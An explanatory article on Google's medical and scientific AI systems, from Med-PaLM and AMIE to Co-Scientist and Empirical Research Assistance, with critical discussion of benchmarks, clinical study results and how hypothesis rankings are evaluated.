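# Google Research's AI for science and health, from Med-PaLM to Co-Scientist

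## Who does the work, and the medical models it began with

Google Research is Google's research division. Its staff work on machine learning, computer science, quantum computing and the natural sciences, according to *Dr. James Manyika*, XPRIZE's biography of the executive who oversees it. The division builds AI for medicine and scientific research with Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops the Gemini models, and Google Cloud, which sells computing services to organisations. Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2, from 2022 and 2023, answer written medical questions. AMIE, a system that questions patients and suggests diagnoses, followed in January 2024, and Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that proposes and ranks research hypotheses, in February 2025.

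### The organisations and the people

James Manyika is a senior vice-president of Google and its President for Research, Labs, Technology & Society. He reports to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and oversees Google Research and Google Labs, which releases experimental products. Yossi Matias, a vice-president, is general manager of Google Research.

Google DeepMind changed leaders in August 2026. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff that Demis Hassabis would stop running the laboratory day to day and become its chair, as well as chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu would lead the laboratory instead. Pichai also announced that Jeff Dean, chief scientist of both Google Research and Google DeepMind since 2023, was leaving to co-found an independent company. They announced no change in the management of Google Research.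 Google's *Featured authors*, a staff list that already gives Hassabis's new title, still shows Manyika in his old post.

The division of labour between the three units is less clear than the organisation chart suggests. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2026) has 51 authors: 15 at Google Cloud's AI research group in Zurich, 15 at Google DeepMind, 13 at Google Research and eight at outside institutions, including Stanford and Imperial College London. Of the nine marked as equal first contributors, seven are at Google Cloud, two at DeepMind and none at Google Research.

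Researchers also move between Google's labs. Alan Karthikesalingam and Vivek Natarajan led the AMIE project, and *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) lists both at Google Research. The Co-Scientist paper lists both at DeepMind. Google's announcements of the project shifted the same way. When Google launched the "AI co-scientist" in February 2025, it sent readers to the Google Research blog for details. By 19 May 2026 DeepMind's site had its own announcement, *Co-Scientist* (Google DeepMind, 2026), which credits the version for outside users jointly to DeepMind, Research, Cloud and Labs. The name "Google Research's Co-Scientist" is therefore imprecise, though not wrong.

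### Language models, agents and benchmarks

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next word, or piece of a word. Engineers train it by running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. PaLM, the Google model from which Med-PaLM takes its name, has 540 billion parameters. To write an answer, a program picks a next word, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Further training on examples of instructions with good responses makes the model useful for answering questions. Training favors likely text, which is often true, but a model can still produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one, which is an obvious worry in medicine.

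An agent is a language model with a goal, a set of instructions and some tools, such as a search engine or a database. The model writes the next step, then ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input so that the model can choose another step. Several agents can run on the same model and differ only in their instructions. Co-Scientist is a team of agents. Med-PaLM is not an agent in this sense, since it takes a question and returns an answer.

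A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. Benchmarks are cheap to run and let researchers compare models on identical questions. But public questions may have appeared in a model's training text, which inflates its score, and a benchmark measures only what its format allows.

### Med-PaLM

The first Med-PaLM paper, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), appeared as a preprint in December 2022 and in *Nature* the following July. It introduced MultiMedQA, a benchmark that combines six existing question sets with a new one. MedQA holds multiple-choice questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and MedMCQA holds questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In PubMedQA, the task is to decide whether the abstract of a research paper supports a conclusion. Another set is a selection of medical topics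 from MMLU, a general academic test. LiveQA and MedicationQA contain questions from members of the public. The new set, HealthSearchQA, adds more than 3,000 health questions that people commonly type into search engines. These consumer questions have no answer key, so people have to judge the replies.

The team began with Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with general instruction training but no special medical training. It scored 67.6% on MedQA, about 17 percentage points above the best earlier result and above the rough pass mark of 60%. Part of the gain came from showing the model worked examples, having it write out its reasoning, and taking the most common of several sampled answers.

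Flan-PaLM's long answers to consumer questions were much less impressive. Clinicians judged only 61.9% of them to agree with scientific consensus. To improve them, the team used a method it called instruction prompt tuning, which left all 540 billion of the model's parameters unchanged and learned a "soft prompt", a sequence of 100 vectors placed before the written text in the model's input. Each vector is a list of 18,432 numbers, the same size as the vectors PaLM uses to represent pieces of words, but it need not correspond to any actual word. During training, the software compared the model's output with example answers written by clinicians and adjusted only the soft prompt, about 1.84 million numbers in all. Ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the model's own parameters, usually needs a lot of data, but 40 examples were enough to train the soft prompt. The soft prompt was followed by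 an ordinary written prompt, with instructions and sample answers suited to the type of question.

The result was Med-PaLM. Nine clinicians from the United States, the United Kingdom and India rated its answers to 140 consumer questions, along with answers by Flan-PaLM and other clinicians, without knowing the source of each answer.

| Clinicians' judgement of the answers | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
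|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Contains incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |

Med-PaLM's reputation came from the results in the first two rows, but the third deserves as much attention. Tuning brought the answers into line with consensus and made them look far safer, yet nearly one in five still contained something that did not belong there, compared with about one in seventy of the clinicians' answers. Lay readers also found the clinicians' answers helpful more often (91.1% against 80.3%). Only one clinician or lay reader rated each answer, so small differences in these figures mean little, but the gap in the third row is large.

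Tuning on 40 examples did not improve the exam score, which was 67.2% for Med-PaLM. The general model already contained enough knowledge to pass. The tuning changed how the model wrote its answers, and even in this first paper the exam score was a poor guide to their quality.

### Med-PaLM 2 and what replaced it

Med-PaLM 2 followed in the spring of 2023. Singhal, Tu and colleagues started from a newer general model, PaLM 2, and this time fine-tuned the model itself on medical question sets, as they describe in the journal version of the work, *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (2025). They also added a procedure called ensemble refinement. The model first writes several separate lines of reasoning about a question, then receives all of them as input and writes a new answer. This second step is repeated many times, and the most common answer becomes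 the final one. The best score on MedQA rose to 86.5%.

For long answers, the team switched from ratings to direct comparisons, in which physicians chose the better of two answers to the same question on each of nine criteria. Across 1,066 consumer questions, they preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of other physicians on eight criteria, including agreement with consensus and likelihood of harm. The exception was inaccurate or irrelevant information, the same weakness as before. The model's answers tended to be longer, which can make an answer look more thorough, and the physicians who wrote the competing answers had no patient in front of them and no examples of answers the raters would like. In a small pilot using questions doctors had raised while treating patients, specialists preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to generalist physicians' 65% of the time, but overall they preferred other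 specialists' answers to the model's.

Special medical versions of general models soon lost much of their advantage. In November 2023, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* that OpenAI's GPT-4, a general model, reached 90.2% on MedQA through prompting alone. Google moved its medical research to Gemini, its general family of models. Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, reported 91.1% for Med-Gemini, a version with further medical training that searches the web when its sampled answers disagree. They also had clinicians recheck the MedQA test questions. About 7% were unfit for scoring because information was missing, the official answer was wrong or more than one answer was defensible, so at scores this high a gain of a point or two is very little evidence of greater medical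 ability.

Google took a different approach with MedGemma, a set of open models it released in May 2025. Anyone who accepts the licence can download the parameters, run them on their own machines and train them further, so a hospital can use the models without sending patient records elsewhere. The first release had a version with 4 billion parameters that reads both medical images and text, and one with 27 billion for text only. The larger version fits on a single high-end processor, and Google reported that it scored 87.7% on MedQA, slightly above Med-PaLM 2. Google offers MedGemma as a starting point for developers, who must test whatever they build before any clinical use.

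### Why a high exam score is not enough

The MedQA test set has 1,273 questions, each with four or five possible answers. In a typical question of this type, a sixty-year-old woman has sudden chest pain that is worse when she breathes in, a swollen calf and a history of a long flight two days earlier. The test-taker must choose the most likely diagnosis, which is a blood clot in the lung. The question's writer has already done much of the medical work by picking out the three facts that matter and putting them in medical order.

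A patient might tell her doctor only that her chest hurts. The doctor has to think to ask about travel and about her legs while heart attack, pneumonia and a pulled muscle are all still possible. The patient may not connect a problem in her calf with her chest pain, or may be frightened and play the pain down. Each reply changes what is worth asking next, and at some point the doctor must decide that she knows enough to act, or that it is too dangerous to keep asking questions. She has no list of options to choose from. Tu and colleagues note that in some settings doctors are thought to reach 60–80% of diagnoses from the patient's history alone, so a test without this questioning omits a large part of the job.

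Even perfect ratings of the long answers would not show whether the model helps in a clinic, where staff must also examine people, order tests and see them again when a treatment fails. In the rated exchanges, a person types one question and the model writes one reply, with no chance to ask about the person's age or medicines. The raters judged only the text, and nobody followed patients to see what they did after reading an answer.

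Tu and colleagues built AMIE to address the first part of this problem, the conversation. They accepted that language models could already answer single medical questions accurately, but argued that earlier work had not rigorously examined whether a model could take a patient's history or compared it with experienced clinicians at the task. MedQA was no longer the main measure of success, but they still trained AMIE on its 11,450 training questions and on transcripts of real consultations.

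### Gemini for Science

Outside scientists had little access to Co-Scientist in its first year. At the launch in 2025 only members of Google's Trusted Tester Program could try it. On 19 May 2026, the day *Nature* published the Co-Scientist paper, Google opened the door somewhat wider with a collection called Gemini for Science. Kohli and Matias, in *Gemini for Science*, presented three experimental tools on Google Labs:

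- Hypothesis Generation is the version of Co-Scientist for individual researchers.
- Computational Discovery writes and scores thousands of variants of a program in parallel, for example to find a better forecasting model. It uses two other Google systems, AlphaEvolve and Empirical Research Assistance.
- Literature Insights searches papers and arranges their findings in tables. It runs on NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with a chosen set of documents.

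Researchers apply through a form on the Labs site, but applying does not guarantee a place, according to Google's *How to research with Hypothesis Generation*, a help page online in the summer of 2026. Those who get in can have three standard runs and one advanced run going at once, and a run may take several hours. Google also lists Hypothesis Generation among the benefits of AI Ultra, its most expensive consumer subscription, without mentioning the form, so paying for the plan may not be enough to get in.

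Companies and public laboratories get access through Google Cloud, where the tools were in private preview at launch. The drug maker Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer Crop Science and the US National Laboratories were using Co-Scientist in the preview. Kohli and Matias said they expected to admit more organisations in the following months.

Science Skills, the least restricted part of the collection, connects an agent to more than 30 life-science databases and tools. It works in Google Antigravity, a desktop program for running agents that is available to adults, and readers of the announcement could go straight there without filling in an application. On 1 December 2026, Mazumdar, Willmore and colleagues (2026), in *Google Antigravity*, introduced two more skills, one for assembling datasets and one for checking citations.

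Google (2026) intends the Labs tools only for scientific researchers, who must check every claim against its sources before relying on it. The same policy rules out clinical use.

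## AMIE, a system that questions patients and suggests diagnoses

AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, usually consults by text chat and ends with a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Google's researchers tested it with actors before they tried it with patients, and its performance relative to doctors was better with the actors.

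### How it works

Tu and colleagues built the 2024 version by fine-tuning PaLM 2, the general model on which Med-PaLM 2 is based. Transcripts of real consultations were poor training data on their own because they cover a limited range of illnesses and are full of interruptions and half-finished sentences. The team therefore had the model generate simulated consultations. Software first produced short patient histories for thousands of conditions. One copy of the model then played the patient, another played the doctor, and a third, the critic, commented on the doctor's performance. The doctor repeated the same case with those comments in its input. The team fine-tuned the model on the improved dialogues and used the new version to generate the next round.

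This gave AMIE practice with diseases that appear in few transcripts. But a language model wrote the cases, played the patient and graded the doctor, so an error in how the model portrays ill people could go unnoticed at every stage.

By 2025 the medical fine-tuning was gone, as general models had caught up. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, describe a version for use in a clinic that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and got its medical behaviour from written instructions and the software around the model. Throughout the conversation the system keeps a set of notes: a summary of the patient, a working differential diagnosis, a list of information still missing and a draft plan. The notes determine the next question. If a patient reports chest pain and a blood clot in the lung is still on the list, the lack of an answer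 about recent travel is a gap, and AMIE asks about travel. The software moves the conversation through five phases, each with its own instructions:

1. Intake: AMIE greets the patient and asks for basic details and the main complaint.
2. History taking: it asks about symptoms and background, choosing questions from its current hypotheses and the gaps in its notes.
3. Diagnostic validation: it asks questions that separate the remaining candidates, then reads its summary back so that the patient can correct it.
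4. Assessment: it presents possible diagnoses and next steps, with a disclaimer that these are matters to discuss with a doctor.
5. Wrap-up: it answers the patient's questions, and sometimes revises the assessment, until the patient ends the chat.

### Examinations with actors

Medical schools test students with the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE). An actor plays a patient from a written scenario, the student takes the history, and examiners score the encounter against fixed criteria. Google adapted this format to test AMIE online. In the basic design, each actor has two text consultations about the same scenario, one with AMIE and one with a primary care physician (PCP), in random order and without knowing which is which. Specialists then grade the results.

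Tu and colleagues ran the first of these comparisons with 20 PCPs. The version *Nature* published in April 2025 covers 159 scenarios from Canada, the United Kingdom and India. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the PCPs'. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 criteria, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, May 2025) extended AMIE to images and documents. In 105 scenarios, actors could upload phone photographs of a rash, heart tracings or clinical documents, which AMIE, now running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, had to request and interpret. Specialists preferred AMIE to primary care physicians on seven of nine criteria for handling such material and on 29 of 32 general criteria.

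Doctors who agree on a diagnosis may reasonably choose different treatment plans. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, published in *Nature* in June 2026, Liévin, Palepu and colleagues tested AMIE and 21 PCPs on planning treatment in 100 scenarios across five specialties. Each scenario ran over three visits, with new symptoms, test results and responses to treatment along the way. This version of AMIE has two agents. One talks to the patient, while the other retrieves clinical guidelines, reads them in full and writes a plan in a fixed structure, citing the guideline behind each item. The PCPs had the same guidelines, and three specialists rated every plan.

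| Share of plans with a favourable rating (AMIE / PCPs) | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall | 95% / 72% | 96% / 80% | 98% / 81% |
| Treatments appropriate | 87% / 66% | 90% / 62% | 94% / 71% |
| Treatments precise enough | 96% / 62% | 95% / 65% | 95% / 67% |
| Treatments in line with guidelines | 91% / 87% | 93% / 75% | 97% / 79% |

Precision here means naming the antibiotic, its dose and how long to take it, where an earlier AMIE might have suggested only "an antibiotic". A language model can write all this out effortlessly, while a doctor typing to an actor may not bother, so some of the gap probably reflects how much detail each wrote down. The guideline scores also favour AMIE because it was built to cite guidelines and the team wrote the scenarios to match them. The large gap in overall appropriateness is harder to explain in these ways.

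Liévin and colleagues also wrote a multiple-choice test on medicines, RxQA, with 600 questions drawn from American and British drug formularies. On the harder questions, AMIE scored 57.9% with access to the formularies, and the PCPs scored 47.8% with access to the relevant drug labels. On the easier ones, AMIE scored 73.8% and the PCPs 67.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. AMIE still got more than four in ten of the harder questions wrong, which is a poor basis for letting it prescribe unsupervised.

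In August 2026, Palepu introduced the latest version of AMIE, which consults by live video, again in simulated settings (*AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*, 2026). Video removes one objection to the earlier comparisons, which tested PCPs over text chat. PCPs rarely consult that way, and they could not see or hear the patient.

Testing with actors is still open to the objection that an actor has one illness, knows the relevant facts and gives them when asked. Real patients are less reliable, and some mention a second problem only as they are leaving. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) showed how much this can matter in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and assigned them to use either one of three chatbots or any source they liked.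 When the models were given the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than the group without them. The result does not carry over directly to AMIE, because the models were older general chatbots that lacked its methods for asking questions. The participants were also only pretending to be ill. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review of AI for patient intake, note that AMIE's first comparison did not establish how well it would work with patients trying to describe their own symptoms.

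### The Boston clinic study

From April to November 2025, AMIE interviewed patients of Healthcare Associates, a large primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They had booked urgent appointments, in person or remote, for a single complaint. Up to five days before the appointment, each patient chatted with AMIE from home while a physician watched by screen-sharing. The physician was to stop the chat if the patient asked, if the AI caused serious distress, if there was potential for clinical harm, or if the patient was at risk of harming themselves or someone else. After the chat, the physician spoke with the patient and corrected any errors. The patient's own doctor then received the transcript and a summary, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. AMIE also wrote a management plan, which the team used only for research and did not show to the patient or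 the doctor.

Of 114 patients who started, 100 finished the chat. The March 2026 preprint gives its safety result for all 100. Two of them then missed the planned appointment. One had recovered, and the other was outside Massachusetts, where the law did not allow her remote visit. The preprint's diagnostic results cover the 98 who completed both the chat and the appointment. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026, and Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) also gives 98 as the number who completed both steps in that version.

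**Safety.** No supervisor stopped a chat, but the preprint reports three milder interventions: one supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. According to Live Well News, the count in *The Lancet* is higher, with supervisors correcting or adding to as many as six chats and noting one made-up statement. None of these problems met the criteria for stopping a chat, but two of the three interventions in the preprint concerned emergencies, and without a supervisor nobody would have made them before the appointment.

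Zero stops in 98 chats is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If every chat has the same probability *p* of needing a stop, the probability of seeing none in *n* chats is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 98 chats, the upper 95% bound is about 3%. A system that needed stopping once in 33 chats would still have had a 5% chance of finishing the study without a stop, and one that needed it once in a thousand would have had a 90% chance. The practice scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and 3% of those is about 44. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 chats without a stop.

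Even the 3% bound depends on treating all the chats as tests of a single system. Halfway through, after 50 chats, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow. They expected little loss of quality. For either model alone, the bound is about 6%.

The bound also applies only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere. The study excluded pregnant patients, anyone with a mental health complaint, anyone whose records did not list English as their main language, and anyone without a computer, since the supervision did not work on a phone. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, and the 100 who finished amount to about 7% of the urgent visits in the period. The screening missed two people whose pregnancy or mental health concern was not recorded at booking and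 emerged only during the chat. A clinic using AMIE routinely would also see such patients.

Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge most of this, but answer that they deliberately made the stop criteria broad, that constant supervision by a physician was a cautious way to begin, and that 100 patients are enough to judge feasibility. They also concede that patients who knew a doctor was watching may have behaved differently, and that the study could not test whether AMIE sends patients with real emergencies to hospital, because no participant had one.

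Eight weeks after each visit, three internists read the patient's chart and settled on a final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's output. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list of up to seven in 88 of 98 cases (90%), among the first three in 73 (75%) and at the top in 55 (56%). *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the 90% figure remained in the paper after peer review.

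These are good figures for a system that could not examine anyone, order a test or open a health record, but several features of the scoring favoured AMIE. A suggestion that was "very close, but not exact" counted as correct. Two of the three internists who had set the final diagnoses also scored AMIE's lists, and they knew the lists were AMIE's. In 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so AMIE was scored against a clinician's presumptive diagnosis, and the patient's doctor might have read AMIE's list before making it. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in those cases than in the 46 with a test. They may just have been easier, but it is hard to rule out that AMIE's lists influenced some of the diagnoses used to score them. Brodeur and colleagues call the presumptive diagnoses a less robust standard, and they report that accuracy stayed high where a test had confirmed the diagnosis.

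They also found that AMIE's confidence rose over the course of a conversation whether or not it was getting closer to the right diagnosis, so a clinic could not use confidence alone to decide which cases a doctor should check.

Eight physicians rated the diagnoses and plans of AMIE and the primary care physicians (PCPs), with three rating each case, without being told which came from AMIE. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses (p = 0.6) or in the appropriateness (p = 0.1) and safety (p = 1.0) of the plans. The PCPs' plans were rated more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two were equal, so a high one means the study did not detect a difference, but doesn't show that they are equal.

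To hide which diagnosis lists and plans were AMIE's, the team cut both lists in each pair to the same length, usually by shortening AMIE's, and had Gemini rewrite all the plans in one format. This only partly worked. Raters guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct.

Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, reply that the gaps in cost and practicality are to be expected, because the PCPs could examine the patient, read the record and draw on their knowledge of the clinic, while AMIE had only the chat. With less information, a longer list of possible diagnoses and more tests are sensible. This is a fair defence of AMIE's reasoning, but a clinic would still have to pay for the tests. The PCPs also had AMIE's transcript. Where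 they read it, the study compared AMIE with a doctor who had AMIE's help, so it cannot show how either would do alone.

PCPs returned surveys for 60 visits. In 16 of these, they had not had a chance to read the transcript, partly because staff had to email it. In 33 of the other 44, they found it helpful for preparing. The ten doctors with the most study patients said in interviews that they spent less of the visit collecting facts and more of it checking them and discussing what to do. Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat and remained better after the appointment. Yet fewer than half thought AMIE would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy, and these patients were consistently less positive about trust than the actors had been.

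Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), presents the most hopeful reading of the study. The interviews do suggest this, but every patient used AMIE, so there is no comparison group to show whether visits would have gone just as well without it. In their March account, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam state that the study cannot support numerical claims about AMIE's benefit over normal care.

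The evaluation was not independent either. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study, and many of the authors work for Google. All eight physicians who rated the plans are also authors, as are the internists who set the diagnoses, one of whom was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study. This is common in early trials of a new product, and registering the study in advance makes it harder to choose convenient outcomes. But reasonable doctors can differ on the judgements behind the 90% and the "no significant difference", and outside raters could have made them.

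Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam promise larger studies with controlled comparisons. Another intake chatbot, PreA, has been tested in such a trial. According to Sorin and Klang, researchers at two centres in China randomised 2,138 people about to see a specialist. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes without it, and patients who used it rated communication with the doctor higher. The chat took about three and a half minutes, so PreA saved doctors time but patients spent longer overall. A similar trial of AMIE could also count missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

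### The personal health agent

While AMIE is for patients who have an appointment about a complaint, Google's personal health agent is for everyday questions about sleep, exercise and fitness-tracker data. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes its three component agents. One writes and runs code to analyse data from wearable devices and health records, another supplies medical knowledge, and the third coaches the user in setting and following goals. A coordinating program decides which agents to use for each question and combines their answers.

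In October 2026, *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reported on a study of Google's health agent in *Nature*. The agent did better than Gemini on personal health tasks, so its extra structure appears to improve on the general model. But 17% of its summaries had safety gaps. This isn't a rate of injury, because a gap could be anything from a missing warning to advice that would hurt someone who followed it. Still, at about one summary in six, a regular user would soon encounter a gap, and someone asking about their sleep at home has no physician watching the screen, as the patients in Boston did.

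## How Co-Scientist generates and ranks hypotheses

Co-Scientist ranks its hypotheses by having a language model compare them two at a time. It does this because it works on open research questions, where most hypotheses can't yet be checked the way doctors could check AMIE's diagnoses against a patient's later chart. Seven agents, all running on Gemini, share the work.

### From a research goal to a ranked list

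In one example from the paper by Gottweis and colleagues, a scientist asks for a new hypothesis about the cause of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The scientist gives the nuclear pore complex, a gate in the membrane around a cell's nucleus, as a starting point. The hypothesis must involve phosphorylation of one of the gate's proteins. Phosphorylation attaches a phosphate group to a protein, which can change how the protein behaves. The scientist also asks for a detailed mechanism and a feasible experiment.

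The system turns this text into a short plan that lists the scientist's preferences, the criteria for judging ideas (here novelty and feasibility) and any constraints. The Supervisor agent uses the plan to create a queue of tasks, which the other agents carry out in parallel. During the run, the Supervisor receives statistics such as the number of hypotheses awaiting review, and uses them to decide which agents get more computing time and when to stop.

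The Generation agent receives the plan and searches the web for relevant papers. It may also write out a debate among imaginary experts, who criticise and refine an idea over several turns. It then outputs a set of written hypotheses. In an invented example, one hypothesis might be that an overactive enzyme attaches phosphate to a pore protein, which stops the pore from working properly. TDP-43, a protein that belongs mostly inside the nucleus, would then build up outside it and kill the cell.

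The Reflection agent reviews hypotheses. A quick first review, done without searching the literature, rejects hypotheses with obvious mistakes. A fuller review searches for supporting evidence and for earlier papers with the same idea. In the most thorough review, the agent splits the hypothesis into separate claims and checks each on its own, such as whether the enzyme is active in these nerve cells and whether the phosphate affects traffic through the gate. The hypothesis fails if a central claim is false, but a mistaken detail can be repaired. The agent also looks for known facts that the hypothesis ought to explain. Nearly all human cells with a nucleus have these gates, so the invented hypothesis would have to explain why ALS kills some nerve cells and spares most other tissue.

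Google DeepMind says this checking takes up most of the system's computation. The agents can search the web and consult ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, and UniProt, a database of proteins. Google is also testing the use of AlphaFold, its model for predicting protein structures, in a few collaborations.

The Ranking agent receives two hypotheses with their reviews and returns a winner, with reasons. The Proximity agent calculates how similar all the hypotheses in the collection are to one another. This helps the system spot near-duplicates and pair similar hypotheses for ranking, which is more useful than comparing unrelated ones.

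The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on highly ranked ones. It may combine two ideas, simplify one, fill a gap with evidence from the literature or deliberately try something different. The new version competes separately in the tournament and the original always stays in, so a bad revision cannot replace a good idea.

Finally, the Meta-review agent reads the reviews and debates and summarises recurring faults and what tends to win debates. The software adds this summary to the other agents' instructions for the next round, so their output can change during a run even though the model's parameters stay the same. At the end of the run, the Meta-review agent writes the scientist an overview of the best research directions.

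Before then, the scientist can change the goal, review a hypothesis herself, enter her own idea in the tournament or tell the system to pursue one direction further.

### The tournament

The ranking uses Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. Each new hypothesis starts at 1200. Before a match, the two ratings give an expected score for each side, which is its predicted probability of winning if there are no draws:

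E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

After the match, the rating changes according to how far the result departed from that expectation:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. K sets the largest possible change, and this example uses 32, a common value in chess.

Suppose the enzyme hypothesis has just entered at 1200 and is matched against an established one rated 1400. With a 200-point difference, the new hypothesis has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.76 points and rises to about 1224, while its opponent drops to about 1376. If it loses, it falls only to about 1192. An upset moves the ratings about three times as far as the expected result, so a good new hypothesis can climb quickly.

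The Ranking agent decides matches between lower-ranked hypotheses with a single comparison. For matches between top-ranked hypotheses, it writes out a debate over several turns, partly because the order of two texts can affect which one a language model chooses.

The 0.24 in this example is the probability that the judging model will prefer the enzyme hypothesis to its opponent. The tournament does not estimate the probability that the hypothesis is true. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which presents a different approach to automated discovery, describes Co-Scientist as optimising text against the score of an internal judge. Its own method assigns probabilities to competing mechanisms, updates them with data and chooses the experiments that would best distinguish the mechanisms. Co-Scientist also proposes experiments, but does not choose them by this kind of calculation. This contrast is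 fair, but the rival method needs mechanisms that a researcher can write as mathematical models, and a new idea about ALS may be a long way from that.

### Google's tests of the ranking

Gottweis and colleagues made one comparison with known answers, running the system on the hardest part of GPQA, 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by specialists. Answers with higher Elo ratings were more often correct, and choosing the top-rated answer to each question gave an accuracy of 78.4%. The ratings are therefore some guide to truth, at least for questions that existing knowledge can settle, unlike interesting research hypotheses.

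The team then looked at 203 research goals that people had entered into the system. Hypotheses from later in a run had higher ratings than earlier ones, measured by either the single best or the average of the top ten, and ratings were still rising at the end. The team took this as evidence that quality improves with test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a question.

The rise in ratings alone cannot establish that the later hypotheses were better. In the worked match, the winner gained exactly what the loser lost. If every hypothesis enters at 1200 and both sides use the same K, the average stays at 1200 whatever the quality of the hypotheses, and a run that produced only poor ideas would still have a highly rated winner. The rise does show that the judging model preferred the later hypotheses. They may well have been better, since the agents had by then found errors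 and read more papers. But the agents had also received summaries of what tends to win, so they would have learned to write what the judging model favours even if the science had stayed the same.

The comparison with experts and other AI models has the same problem. Seven biomedical experts supplied 15 difficult research goals, each with their "best guess" at an answer. As Co-Scientist ran, its hypotheses overtook both these guesses and the other models' answers in Elo rating. But the ratings came from Co-Scientist's own tournament, and only Co-Scientist had spent hours revising its entries for it. A model judging the entries may also favor Co-Scientist's proposals over the experts' guesses because the proposals are more polished.

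The other models included OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, DeepSeek's R1 and two versions of Gemini 2.0. All date from late 2024 or early 2025, so the result does not show whether Co-Scientist would beat a model current at the end of 2026 on the same question with the same computing budget. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledged at the time that some of the newer reasoning models were competitive while using far less computation.

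Experts evaluated Co-Scientist's output for 11 of the 15 goals. They rated it 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. They also ranked it against the output of three other models, and its average rank was 2.36, where 1 is best.

Co-Scientist's average rank of 2.36 was narrowly the best of the four. The average rank among four systems has to be 2.5, so the other three averaged about 2.55. If the experts had ranked the outputs at random, Co-Scientist would still have had about a 40% chance of averaging 2.36 or better over 11 goals. Its ratings for novelty and impact are respectable. The experts had set the goals themselves, so they were well placed to judge the outputs, but each already had a favourite answer in mind. The Elo curves suggest a much stronger result, but this comparison is too small to show that scientists prefer Co-Scientist's ideas to those of a single model. A much larger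 one, with judges who had no part in choosing the goals, might find a real advantage.

### A search with an outside score

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) also generates, ranks and revises candidates, but its candidates are computer programs. *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered empirical software* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2025) introduced ERA as a system for writing "empirical software", or programs meant to score well on a measurable scientific task. The scientist supplies the task, the data and the scoring rule. A language model writes a program, ordinary software runs it and records the score, and the model writes variations.

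This can produce thousands of programs, arranged in a tree where each program branches from the one it modifies. ERA chooses which program to modify next by balancing its score against how much the search has already explored around it. Always modifying the highest-scoring program would be faster at first, but could leave the search stuck making small improvements to a mediocre method.

In one of the six tasks, predicting COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States, ERA produced 14 models that beat the combined forecast published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In another, merging single-cell measurements from different laboratories, it found 40 methods that beat the best published ones. The best of these combined two existing methods and improved on the best earlier score by 14%.

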